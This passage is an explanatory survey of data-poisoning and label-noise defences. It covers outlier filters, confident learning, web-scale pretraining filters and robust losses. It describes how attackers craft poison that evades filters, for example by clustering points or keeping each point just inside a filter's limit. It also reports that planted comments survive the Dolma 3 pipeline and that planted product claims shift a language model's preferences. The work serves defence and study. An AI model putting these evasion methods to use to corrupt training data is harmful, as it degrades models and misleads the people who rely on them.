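This assumption is weaker when the data have many features. Suppose each e-mail has 5,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary e-mail then lies about √5,000, or 71, from the class centre, because many small differences add up. A poisoned e-mail can be exactly average in 4,999 features and 71 standard deviations out in the last one, and its distance from the centre will also be about 71. If such e-mails make up 3% of the class, they move the average of that feature by about two standard deviations. The slab filter was designed to address this problem, but it measures distance in only one direction.

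### Testing what each example does to the model

Nelson and colleagues proposed a more direct test, called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), in the same paper as their attack on SpamBayes. The developer trains one model on a small set of trusted examples and another on the same set plus one candidate. If the candidate makes the model clearly worse on held-out messages, the developer rejects it.

RONI can detect poisoned examples even if they are correctly labelled and aren't outliers. This makes it suitable against the dictionary attack, in which every label was correct and each message changed the scores of tens of thousands of words.

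However, RONI needs at least one extra training run per candidate, which is practical for a filter that counts words but not for a large network. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, note that the method scales poorly and point to influence functions, which need less computation because they estimate an example's effect without retraining.

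Testing examples one at a time can also miss small effects. With 100 held-out messages, measured accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point. A poisoned example that lowers accuracy by 0.01 points would pass this test, even if a thousand of them together would seriously harm the model.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues correct suspicious labels instead of discarding the examples. For each training example, their method finds the *k* other examples most similar to it and the most common label among them. If the share of these neighbours with that label reaches a set threshold, the method assigns that label to the example. Otherwise, the example keeps its own label.

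The method assumes that attackers flip the labels of clear examples, far from the boundary between the classes, because those flips do the most damage. These examples usually have correctly labelled neighbours.

Paudice and colleagues tested relabelling on tumour diagnosis, spam detection, and distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, with 100 training examples for each. Their attack tried every possible label flip, kept the one that raised the loss most, and repeated the search. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 for tumours, 4.5 for spam and 6.0 for digits. Relabelling brought the error back to about its level without the attack for tumours and spam, and to very slightly above that level for digits.

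Relabelling also made the classifier slightly worse when there was no attack, probably because it changed some correct labels where the classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expect these mistakes to fall about equally on both classes and so do little harm. They relied on a trusted validation set to choose *k*.

The attack in this test was designed without taking the defence into account. Suppose an attacker flips seven labels in a group of eleven nearly identical examples, and the developer uses *k* = 10 with a simple majority. Each of the four correctly labelled examples has seven flipped neighbours, so the method relabels it wrongly. Each flipped example has six flipped neighbours and keeps its wrong label, so all eleven end up mislabelled. Paudice and colleagues leave attacks with coordinated points to future research.

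### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses a model's predictions to find wrong labels and estimate which classes people confuse. The developer splits the data into four parts, trains a model on three and predicts the labels of the fourth, then repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

The next step sets a threshold for each class: the average probability the model gives to that class among the examples that carry its label. An example counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins. Here is the procedure for eight made-up e-mails:

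| E-mail | Given label | Probability of spam | Probability of legitimate | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | spam | 0.95 | 0.05 | spam |
| B | spam | 0.90 | 0.10 | spam |
| C | spam | 0.85 | 0.15 | spam |
| D | spam | 0.10 | 0.90 | legitimate |
| E | legitimate | 0.05 | 0.95 | legitimate |
| F | legitimate | 0.10 | 0.90 | legitimate |
| G | legitimate | 0.60 | 0.40 | undecided |
| H | legitimate | 0.85 | 0.15 | spam |

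The spam threshold is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, which is 0.70. The threshold for legitimate mail is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.15, which is 0.60. The method flags D and H. A simpler rule that flags every disagreement between label and prediction would also flag G, which this method doesn't flag because G reaches neither threshold.

The counts also give estimated error rates. One in four e-mails labelled "spam" is probably legitimate, and one in three of the decided e-mails labelled "legitimate" is probably spam. In ImageNet, the largest such count was 645 images labelled "projectile" that probably showed missiles. The method also revealed that two separate classes were both named "maillot".

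#### How well it works

Northcutt and colleagues gave some CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, with different error rates for different classes. With 20% of the labels wrong, a ResNet-50 scored 78.4% when trained on all the images and 91.1% when trained after confident learning had removed those it identified as probably mislabelled. Filtering raised the score from 60.2% to 86.7% with 40% of the labels wrong, but only from 27.0% to 32.4% with 70% wrong.

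At 20% noise, the method found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged were wrong. In a dataset of 50,000 images, removing every flagged image would discard about 8,600 mislabelled images and 4,200 correctly labelled ones, or about a tenth of the good data. About 1,400 errors would remain among 37,200 images, reducing the noise rate from 20% to under 4%.

Real errors are harder to find. When people reviewed 500 ImageNet images that a variant of the method had flagged, only 58% had a real problem, even counting images that fit several classes. *Confident Learning* also reports a gain on Amazon reviews, where accuracy after 50 passes through the data rose from 84.4% to 90.2%. That test favoured the method, because the researchers had made the training set noisier by filling about a quarter of it with reviews that the same methods had already flagged. Some of the flagged labels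 were right, including that of a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", where the classifier missed the sarcasm.

Confident learning assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class, but the CIFAR-N experiments showed that people's mistakes also depend on the individual image. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match well with the errors that people recognised.

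#### When most labels in a class are wrong

The thresholds can help even when most of a class is mislabelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and an attacker relabels 60% of the cats as dogs but changes no dog labels. A perfectly calibrated model gives each cat image a probability of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". The threshold for "cat" is 0.4, because only real cats still carry that label. The threshold for "dog" is 0.85, because real dogs score 1.0 and raise the average. A mislabelled cat meets the "cat" threshold but not the "dog" threshold, so the method correctly identifies it as a cat.

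If the attacker also relabels 60% of the dogs as cats, both thresholds become 0.52. The method then flags the correct labels and accepts the wrong ones. No program could do better from these data alone, since nothing in them shows which name belongs to which animal. In a balanced set with ten classes, this attack changes 12% of all labels.

Confident learning also offers little protection against unlearnable examples or dictionary e-mails, whose labels are correct.

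#### Language models as label checkers

A developer can also ask a language model whether each label is right. This check may be unreliable, because in the audit of the Anthropic HH preference data, the models used as checkers often flagged different labels as wrong. An attacker could also test poisoned examples on a public model beforehand and submit only those it marks as correct.

### Attacks that anticipate the filter

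Koh and colleagues designed three attacks to get past all five outlier filters. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the learning method, and could add up to 3% poisoned data. The developer removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, which is more data than the attacker had added, and trained a linear SVM on the rest. Koh and colleagues ran the filters one at a time and judged each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most.

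| Task | Clean training examples | Error without poison | Error after the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails, spam or not | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Handwritten digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

For the Enron data, 3% is about 124 e-mails. The older attacks Koh and colleagues tried did not account for filters, and all of them failed against these defences.

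#### Why the poison gets through

Natural errors usually arise independently, but an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples. If they lie close together, each one has near neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter doesn't flag them. A cluster also becomes one of the data's main patterns, which weakens the subspace filter. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken an attack on a linear SVM or logistic regression. If the filter's limits are fixed and have a suitable shape, two distinct points, one per class and repeated many times, can have the same effect as any more varied set of poisoned examples. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can make the copies differ with small random changes.

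To get past the class-centre and slab filters, the attacker keeps every poisoned example just inside the filter's limit. Their combined effect is still large, as in the case with 5,000 features. Clustering the poisoned examples doesn't work against these filters, because 3% of the data can barely move a class average.

The loss filter is harder for attackers to plan for because it depends on a model trained partly on the poison. Two of the attacks therefore first choose a bad model, then select examples that this model fits well. If training ends near the chosen model, the poison has a low loss and the clean examples look more suspicious.

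The digit dataset was hard to attack partly because its two classes are easy to separate and the slab filter leaves little room between them. An earlier proof had shown that no attack of this size could do much harm on this dataset when the developer used both the centre and slab filters.

#### How far the result extends

The attacker in these experiments knew a great deal. When the developer used a different loss or trained for only one pass, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter stopped much of the damage. An attacker who could only flip labels did significantly less harm. The poisoned e-mails were lists of word counts that did not have to form sentences, so a person reading them might have noticed that something was wrong.

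Koh and colleagues attacked only linear models and left open whether their attacks work on neural networks. The weakness they exploited is more general, though. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) makes the same criticism of filters that search for outliers in a network's internal features. Cinà and colleagues point out that disguising an attack weakens it, since smaller changes to the data have less effect on the model. They add that few researchers have tested defences against attackers who know about those defences, so the limits of most defences remain unclear.

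### Trusted data, combined filters and limits per source

A developer with some trusted examples can measure each training example's distance only from those, so that clustered poison examples no longer make each other look normal. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set is enough. A small set may lack rare kinds of good example, which the filter would then reject. If the set is large, the developer can train on it alone. Attackers can also target the trusted set, since correctly labelled poison could get past the people who check it.

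Using several filters together forces the attacker to stay within every filter's limits. How much this helps depends on the filters. When Koh and colleagues dropped the slab filter from those the attack had to pass, 1% poison raised the error on the digits to 4%. Dropping the nearest-neighbour and subspace filters made no difference. The three attacks were already designed to pass all five filters, so running all five together would probably have stopped little more. It would also remove more good data, because five filters that each independently drop 5% remove 23% in total.

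A limit on how many examples each source may contribute applies regardless of what the poisoned examples look like. If no account may contribute more than ten examples, an attacker who wants to add 1,800 needs 180 accounts. This makes the attack more expensive, although accounts are often cheap. Cinà and colleagues recommend restricting who can change training data, collecting it at varied times and places, and recording who supplied each example. A developer with these records who finds one bad example can then check everything else from the same source.

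Developers can also compare data from different periods, assuming that an attack is confined to a short time. A patient attacker can evade this by adding a little poison every week. Other defences allow for some poison getting through and [limit its effect during training].

### Repairing a model after training

A developer who discovers the poison only after training can delete it and retrain, which works if they have found all of it. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes how retraining fails against backdoors when unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. With an availability attack, removing some of the poison should at least reduce the damage, but the rest will still affect the new model.

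Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have tried machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. They developed the technique for privacy, to handle requests from people who want a company to delete their data. In those cases the company knows exactly which records to remove, but a developer who has been attacked usually knows only some of the bad examples. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024.

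A developer who has identified every bad example may still be unable to repair the model. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels, and assumed that the developer had identified all of them. Success varied with the type of attack and its settings. One method, PGU, could not maintain the model's test accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. This is probably because many unlearning methods make small corrections to the parameters, whereas a successful availability attack has changed the model a great deal.

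Unlearning can reduce accuracy. Schoepf and Foster report that their method, which removes backdoors using a partial list of the poisoned examples, lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on. Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit specially chosen data and then ask for its deletion, which slows down unlearning methods whose running time depends on the data. The company has to pay for the extra computation even if the model's accuracy never falls.

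## How much bad text web-scale filtering removes

Language model developers discard most of the text they collect from the web. Dolma 3, an open dataset, used 3.15 billion of an initial 252.6 billion documents, about one in 80. The filters are good at removing gibberish and repetition, but they do not check whether a statement is true. In a 2026 simulation, pages with planted comments passed the filters about three quarters as often as pages with ordinary comments.

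### From crawl to training set

Testing each page by retraining a model is impossible at this scale, so developers run web text through a series of cheap steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the steps behind Dolma 3. The pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. A program first extracts the text from each page's code and drops menus and similar clutter. Later steps reduce the number of documents:

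| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Page code and menus | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language identification | Spam, odd symbols, repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ only slightly, for example in their headers | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Standard text that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
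| Selection by topic and quality | Mostly low-scoring pages | 3.15 billion |

The rules are mostly simple counts. They drop pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, or contain too much repeated text. They also drop pages that contain common spam phrases or come from blocklisted sites. A small classifier then identifies each page's language. The random tokens that Ru and colleagues added to pretraining text would probably fail several of these tests.

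Deduplication removed three quarters of the remaining documents, so an attacker gains little by publishing the same page a thousand times. But most of what these early steps remove is harmless, such as second copies of good articles and pages in Portuguese, so "one in 80" does not measure how much of the web is bad.

The last step uses a quality classifier, which Dolma 3 adapts from DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open project for comparing training datasets. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), DCLM's developers trained the original classifier to distinguish "good" text from a random sample of web pages. The good text contains synthetic instructions with answers, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The classifier scores every page by how closely it resembles the good text.

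In Dolma 3, the scores determine whether and how often each page appears in training. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are discarded and the top 5% are repeated seven times. A poisoned page that scored in the top 5% would also be repeated seven times.

### What filtering adds to performance

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) tested several of these steps by training models on differently processed versions of the same web data. Its main score is average accuracy over 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

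Models of 1.4 billion parameters scored 24.1 and 24.5 when trained on text extracted by two specialised programs, compared with 20.7 when trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.

The quality classifier raised the score from 27.5, with no quality filter, to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6, and keeping pages with low next-token loss under a small language model gave 29.0. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most lowered the score to 26.1. The loss filter should catch gibberish, because random text is hard to predict, but a fluent false sentence can have low loss.

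Li and colleagues found that strict filtering worked better than lenient filtering. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models scored 41.0 when trained on the top 10% of pages and 38.7 when trained on the top 20%. The choice of good examples for the filter mattered more. With Wikipedia as the good examples, a model trained on the top 10% scored only 35.7.

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, another open web dataset, chosen for educational value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its developers had Llama 3 70B rate a sample of pages, then trained a small model to predict the ratings for the rest. On a broad multiple-choice exam, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched one trained on Matrix, a rival dataset, while using almost ten times fewer training tokens. In the DCLM comparison, training on 280 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu gave a main score of 41.9, while training on the same number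 from DCLM's own filtered dataset gave 48.9.

Li and colleagues could not sufficiently explore the variation between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. All these experiments used ordinary web text, so they are good evidence that filtering helps against accidental low quality, but not that it helps against an attacker.

### The classifiers mostly judge style

Classifiers can measure different kinds of quality and therefore select different pages. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers and found that, of the pages at least one rated as high quality, only 10% received that rating from both. Some developers therefore combine the two approaches. *GneissWeb* (2025), for example, uses the DCLM classifier with a second one trained partly on text with high educational value.

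*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that DCLM-type classifiers tend to misclassify news articles as low quality. News is common in the random web sample but largely absent from the good examples, which are mostly questions and answers. A careful news report can therefore score below a confident but wrong forum answer.

Human opinion is not an obvious substitute. Li and colleagues found that people's judgements of quality were of limited value for choosing training data.

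### The HALFLIFE estimate

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted by outsiders would survive such a pipeline. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probability that a page can carry such text by the probabilities that the text survives extraction and filtering.

One study of public comments used 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the open Dolma 3 tools.

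| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together passed 5.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. They therefore removed most of the poisoned pages for reasons that had little to do with the poison. Relative to ordinary pages with comments, they reduced the poison by only about a quarter.

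Deduplication made no difference in this test. It compared whole documents, and two different articles remain different when the same comment appears under both.

The wording of the comments also seemed to matter little. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds and told it which ones had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page carrying it scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

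#### How far to trust the 0.13%

The estimate assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comments. Graf and colleagues found in a separate count that fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted comments without an account. Including only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, if their text survived filtering equally often. Some sites also block automated posts in ways that can't be seen in a stored copy of the page.

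Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of an already filtered collection. Filtering removes most clean pages too, so the poisoned share of the final dataset would be higher than 0.13%. For example, if 7% of all crawled pages passed the same filters, the poisoned share would be nearly 2%.

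The result also comes from a single pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. Other kinds of outside text survive much less often. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots and found no text advertisements in the stored pages, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. Even after that code ran, no advertiser's own text appeared in the extracted page.

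### Rewriting by a language model

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. They want to improve poor text instead of discarding it, but rewriting also acts as a filter.

Graf and colleagues tested paraphrasing on poisoned pages that had already passed every other step. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of 257 documents, and word-for-word repetition of an earlier passage survived in 1.0% of 310. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents.

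This is expected, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text and changes its form. Unlike random characters, a false claim has a meaning to keep, and the rewriting model had no instruction to check whether the claim was true. Rewriting may even make the claim harder to detect later, because it removes the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that might have exposed it.

### What this means for general degradation

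Gibberish is the easiest text to produce in bulk for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. But filters and rewriting are good at removing it, and the pretraining experiments showed that it does little harm when it gets through.

An attacker would also need a very large amount of text to get past the filters. In those experiments, random text making up 5% of the training data raised the loss by only about 0.2%. The final Dolma 3 mix contains 4.51 trillion tokens of web text, and 5% of that is about 226 billion. If each comment were roughly 50 tokens long, 4.5 billion comments would have to survive filtering, which is more than the number of web documents in the mix.

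Fluent falsehoods pass more easily, but each one affects only a narrow subject. Filtering may not reduce their share of the text on that subject. In the earlier drug-dose example, 60% of the pages were false, and that share stays the same if true and false pages pass the filters at the same rate. The share could rise if the correct pages are news reports and the false ones are written as questions and answers.

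Graf and colleagues confirmed that planted claims can affect a model. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.1% of the tokens promoted one company or product over another. The largest model preferred the promoted one in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean instructions removed most of the effect, and the figures became 54.0% and 51.3%.

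Style filters will probably also miss much of Poison Fountain's subtly broken code, although developers can run tests on code, which they can't do with most prose.

### Controls that do not judge content

Since filters cannot tell a true claim from a false one, developers also need controls that work whatever the text says.

Source records show where each document came from and when. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists them among the defences against poisoned data, along with access control and digitally signed datasets. Graf and colleagues suggest also recording which parts of a page its visitors wrote. The developer could then keep the article and leave out the comments, but would lose useful discussions.

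Fixed snapshots keep later changes out of the training data. Dolma 3's web text ends on 31 December 2024, so it can't include anything published after that date, such as text from Poison Fountain. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the pages behind them can change before a developer downloads them. Storing the text itself avoids this. A digital signature then shows whether anyone has altered the stored copy, but it doesn't protect against poison that was already there when the developer signed it. Comparing snapshots from different dates can help find such poison, because it shows which user-written text is new and deserves a closer check. Old snapshots are safer from recent attacks, but a model trained only on them lacks information about recent events.

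As with labelled data, limiting how much text each website contributes works against an attacker who relies on a single source. It does little against comments scattered over thousands of sites, because no single site exceeds its limit. Limiting repetition helps in both cases because it caps the weight of any one document, and Dolma 3 sets this limit at seven copies.

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *Envenenar la IA*, an article in the Spanish newspaper Segre, Article 10 requires strict data governance, including checks on the data's origin and collection, and Article 15 requires the systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December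 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

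## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Filters miss some wrong labels, so developers also use robust training, which changes the loss or the training procedure to limit the influence of the remaining errors. These methods work well against random errors. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, the DivideMix method scored 15 percentage points higher than ordinary training, but this advantage disappeared when an attacker chose which labels to flip.

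### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can adjust the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived the adjustment for two classes. When both classes have the same noise rate η,

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss on the given label − η × loss on the other label] / (1 − 2η)

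Suppose η is 20% and the model gives an e-mail's true class a probability of 91%. The loss is 0.1 on the true label and 2.4 on the wrong one. The corrected loss is (0.08 − 0.48) / 0.6 = −0.67 if the e-mail carries its true label and (1.92 − 0.02) / 0.6 = 3.17 if it carries the wrong one. Four e-mails in five carry the true label, so the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.67) + 0.2 × 3.17 = 0.1, the same as with clean labels. Without the correction, the average would be 0.56.

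The correction removes the bias, but training still needs more data. At η = 45%, the same e-mail has a corrected loss of either −10.25 or 12.75. The expected value is still 0.1, but the average gets close to it only over a great many e-mails.

When the error rates are unequal, a developer can instead weight the two labels differently. The earlier spam filter blocked too much mail because its labellers marked 30% of legitimate messages as spam but only 10% of spam as legitimate. Natarajan and colleagues' formula gives a weight of 0.6 to mistakes on mail labelled "legitimate" and 0.4 to those on mail labelled "spam", which moves the cut-off from one third back to one half.

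On artificial data with two cleanly separated classes, the corrected loss gave 98.5% accuracy even with 40% of the labels flipped. Results were worse on real data. On a small set of heart-disease records, accuracy was 83% at 20% noise and 57% at 40%, barely better than always predicting the more common class.

### Several classes

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to any number of classes, using the noise transition matrix. Its backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix, which for two classes gives the formula above. Its forward correction leaves the loss unchanged and passes the model's predictions through the matrix, so that training compares the given label with the label expected after noise.

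Suppose labellers call 30% of cats dogs but never call a dog a cat. The model gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat. The chance that its label is "dog" is then 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 37%. If the label is "dog", the loss is 0.99 (−ln 0.37) instead of 2.30 (−ln 0.1), so a wrong label changes the model less.

The forward correction did better than the backward one in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the backward-corrected loss has no lower limit. With cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss, a network can push the corrected loss towards minus infinity by becoming ever more certain of the labels it sees, which encourages it to memorise wrong labels too.

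If label errors are spread evenly and there is enough data, a large network should not need correction, because the noise doesn't change which classifier is best. Patrini and colleagues still expected correction to help when data are limited.

### Estimating the error rates

A developer can estimate the noise rates by having people check a sample of the labels. Natarajan and colleagues instead tried several rates and kept those that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy data, which required no clean labels.

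Patrini and colleagues estimate the whole matrix from the predictions of a network trained without correction. If an image certainly shows a cat, any uncertainty in the network's prediction of its label must come from the labellers, so the network's probabilities for that image form the "cat" row of the matrix. This requires at least one unmistakable image per class and a network that accurately predicts the probabilities of the noisy labels. A network that has memorised its labels does not meet the second requirement. They call this estimate the bottleneck of their method.

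Overestimating the noise rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. In the e-mail example, where the true rate is 20%, an estimate of 10% gives an average loss of 0.39, so part of the bias remains. An estimate of 30% gives an average loss of −0.48, because training subtracts more than the errors added and rewards overconfidence. Either mistake preserves the order of the two classes if the rates are equal and below one half. This may be why Natarajan and colleagues usually lost little accuracy when they misstated the rates by 10 to 40 points.

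The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) covers ways to use such estimates besides loss correction, including giving suspect examples less weight and replacing each label with a blend of the given label and the model's prediction.

### Losses that limit the pull of each example

Other methods need no estimate of the noise. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the predicted probability of the labelled class approaches zero, so the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability dominate training. Late in training, many of these labels are wrong.

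Absolute error, 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the labelled class, never exceeds 1. Added up over all *K* possible labels, it always comes to *K* − 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. Under symmetric noise, the average loss on an example is therefore

η + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is now the probability of the true class. The noise adds a constant and shrinks the rest by a fixed factor, so the same model minimises the loss with or without it.

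*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves this kind of robustness but warns that absolute error trains slowly. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, found that it can also perform poorly on difficult datasets. They proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

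At *q* = 1 this is absolute error, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The table shows how strongly one example pushes up the network's raw score (before conversion to a probability) for the labelled class.

| Probability of the labelled class | Cross-entropy | Generalised, *q* = 0.7 | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
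| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

An untrained network with 100 classes assigns each class a probability of about 1%. Under absolute error, even a correct label then has only a hundredth of the effect on training that it has under cross-entropy. A correctly labelled image that is hard to classify is indistinguishable from a mislabelled one, so it has the same weak effect.

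Generalised cross-entropy reduces this problem, but existing versions still underfit complex datasets, according to Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*. They propose a version that is convex in the classification margins, and report strong accuracy and faster training, especially with noisy labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) combines absolute error with a loss that keeps adjusting the network on examples it already classifies correctly.

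A bounded loss limits how much one wrong label can affect training, but it doesn't protect a class whose most common label is false.

### Selecting examples with a small loss

Because networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise errors, the examples with a large loss early in training are often the mislabelled ones. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks side by side and uses each to choose data for the other:

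1. Give both networks the same batch of examples.
2. Rank the batch by loss, separately for each network.
3. Keep the examples with the smallest losses. The share kept starts at 100% and falls over the first epochs to about 1 − η.
4. Train each network on the examples that the other one's losses selected.

A single network that selected its own training data would keep the wrong labels it had already begun to fit. Two networks with different starting parameters make partly different errors, so each can filter out some of the other's errors.

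Co-teaching throws away the examples it rejects. DivideMix, from 2019, discards only their labels:

1. Train two networks briefly on all the data, with a penalty on overconfident predictions so that the losses stay spread out.
2. Fit two bell curves to the losses. The position of an example's loss between them gives the probability that its label is correct.
3. Keep the labels that are probably correct and remove the others.
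4. Use the networks' own predictions as labels for the unlabelled images, and train each network on the split made with the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in every epoch. For new images, combine the predictions of both networks.

In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a version of ResNet-18. With 40% symmetric noise, final accuracy was 64.8% for ordinary training, 84.7% for Co-teaching and 94.7% for DivideMix. Later methods have scored higher, including ProMix, a selection method from 2022, which finished at 96.9% in the same test.

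### Staying close to early predictions

A developer can also stop training before the network memorises the wrong labels. In the same test, ordinary training reached 79.9% accuracy at its best epoch, 15 points higher than at the end of training. Zhang, Song and colleagues used the clean test set to find that epoch, but a developer may not have a clean set. If the errors are evenly spread, the developer can use a held-out set with noisy labels instead, because accuracy measured on it still rises with true accuracy.

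Early-learning regularisation lets training continue but discourages the network from abandoning its earlier predictions. For each example, the developer keeps a running average *t* of the probabilities the network has predicted so far. The loss for current probabilities *p* is

cross-entropy + *c* × log(1 − ⟨*p*, *t*⟩)

where *c* is a constant and ⟨*p*, *t*⟩ multiplies the matching probabilities and adds up the results. The second term is lowest when the current and earlier predictions agree.

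Suppose there are two classes and a cat photograph is labelled "dog". The network has so far given "cat" 90%. Switching to 90% "dog" would lower the cross-entropy by 2.2 but raise the logarithm by 1.5. With *c* = 3, memorising the wrong label would therefore raise the total loss by about 2.4. In the CIFAR-10 test, this method reached 91.3% accuracy at its best epoch and ended at 87.8%.

### Trimmed regression

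Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM for regression in 2018. The developer fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits on those points, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

In the earlier example, 100 clean points lie at *x* = 1, *y* = 1, and one poisoned point at *x* = 10, *y* = −10 lowers the slope to 0. At that slope, each clean point has a squared error of 1, and the poisoned point has a squared error of 100. Keeping only the 100 best-fitting points removes the poisoned point, and the next fit gives a slope of 1.

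The attacker can still defeat trimming by moving the point further out. A point at *x* = 200, *y* = −200 pulls the line so close that the point's squared error is only 1.0, compared with 4.0 for each clean point. Trimming then removes a clean point and keeps the poison, and further rounds do not change this. The correct line would still have the smallest trimmed error, zero, but the procedure never reaches it when it starts from this line. Starting from several small random subsets, most of which would miss the poison, solves the problem here, as does limiting the range of *x*.

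The developer also has to decide how many points to keep. Keeping too many leaves poisoned points in the training data, while keeping too few discards unusual but correct ones. If the poisoned points agree with each other and outnumber the clean ones, the attacker's line has the smallest trimmed error.

### When an attacker chooses the flips

Almost all these methods assume that errors occur at random within a class. Natarajan and colleagues mention deliberate corruption as one source of noisy labels, but their proof requires each label to flip independently, and they leave flips chosen by an attacker to future work. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that Biggio and colleagues had already shown in 2011 that such flips could poison even support vector machines trained to be robust.

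Zhang, Song and colleagues tested the assumption on neural networks. Their attack trains a network on the clean data and records, over 120 epochs, which wrong label would give each image the highest loss. It then flips the labels where that loss is highest. The mislabelled images are mostly clear ones, far from the boundary between classes, and they form clusters of similar images. The attacker needs the clean dataset but no knowledge of the defence.

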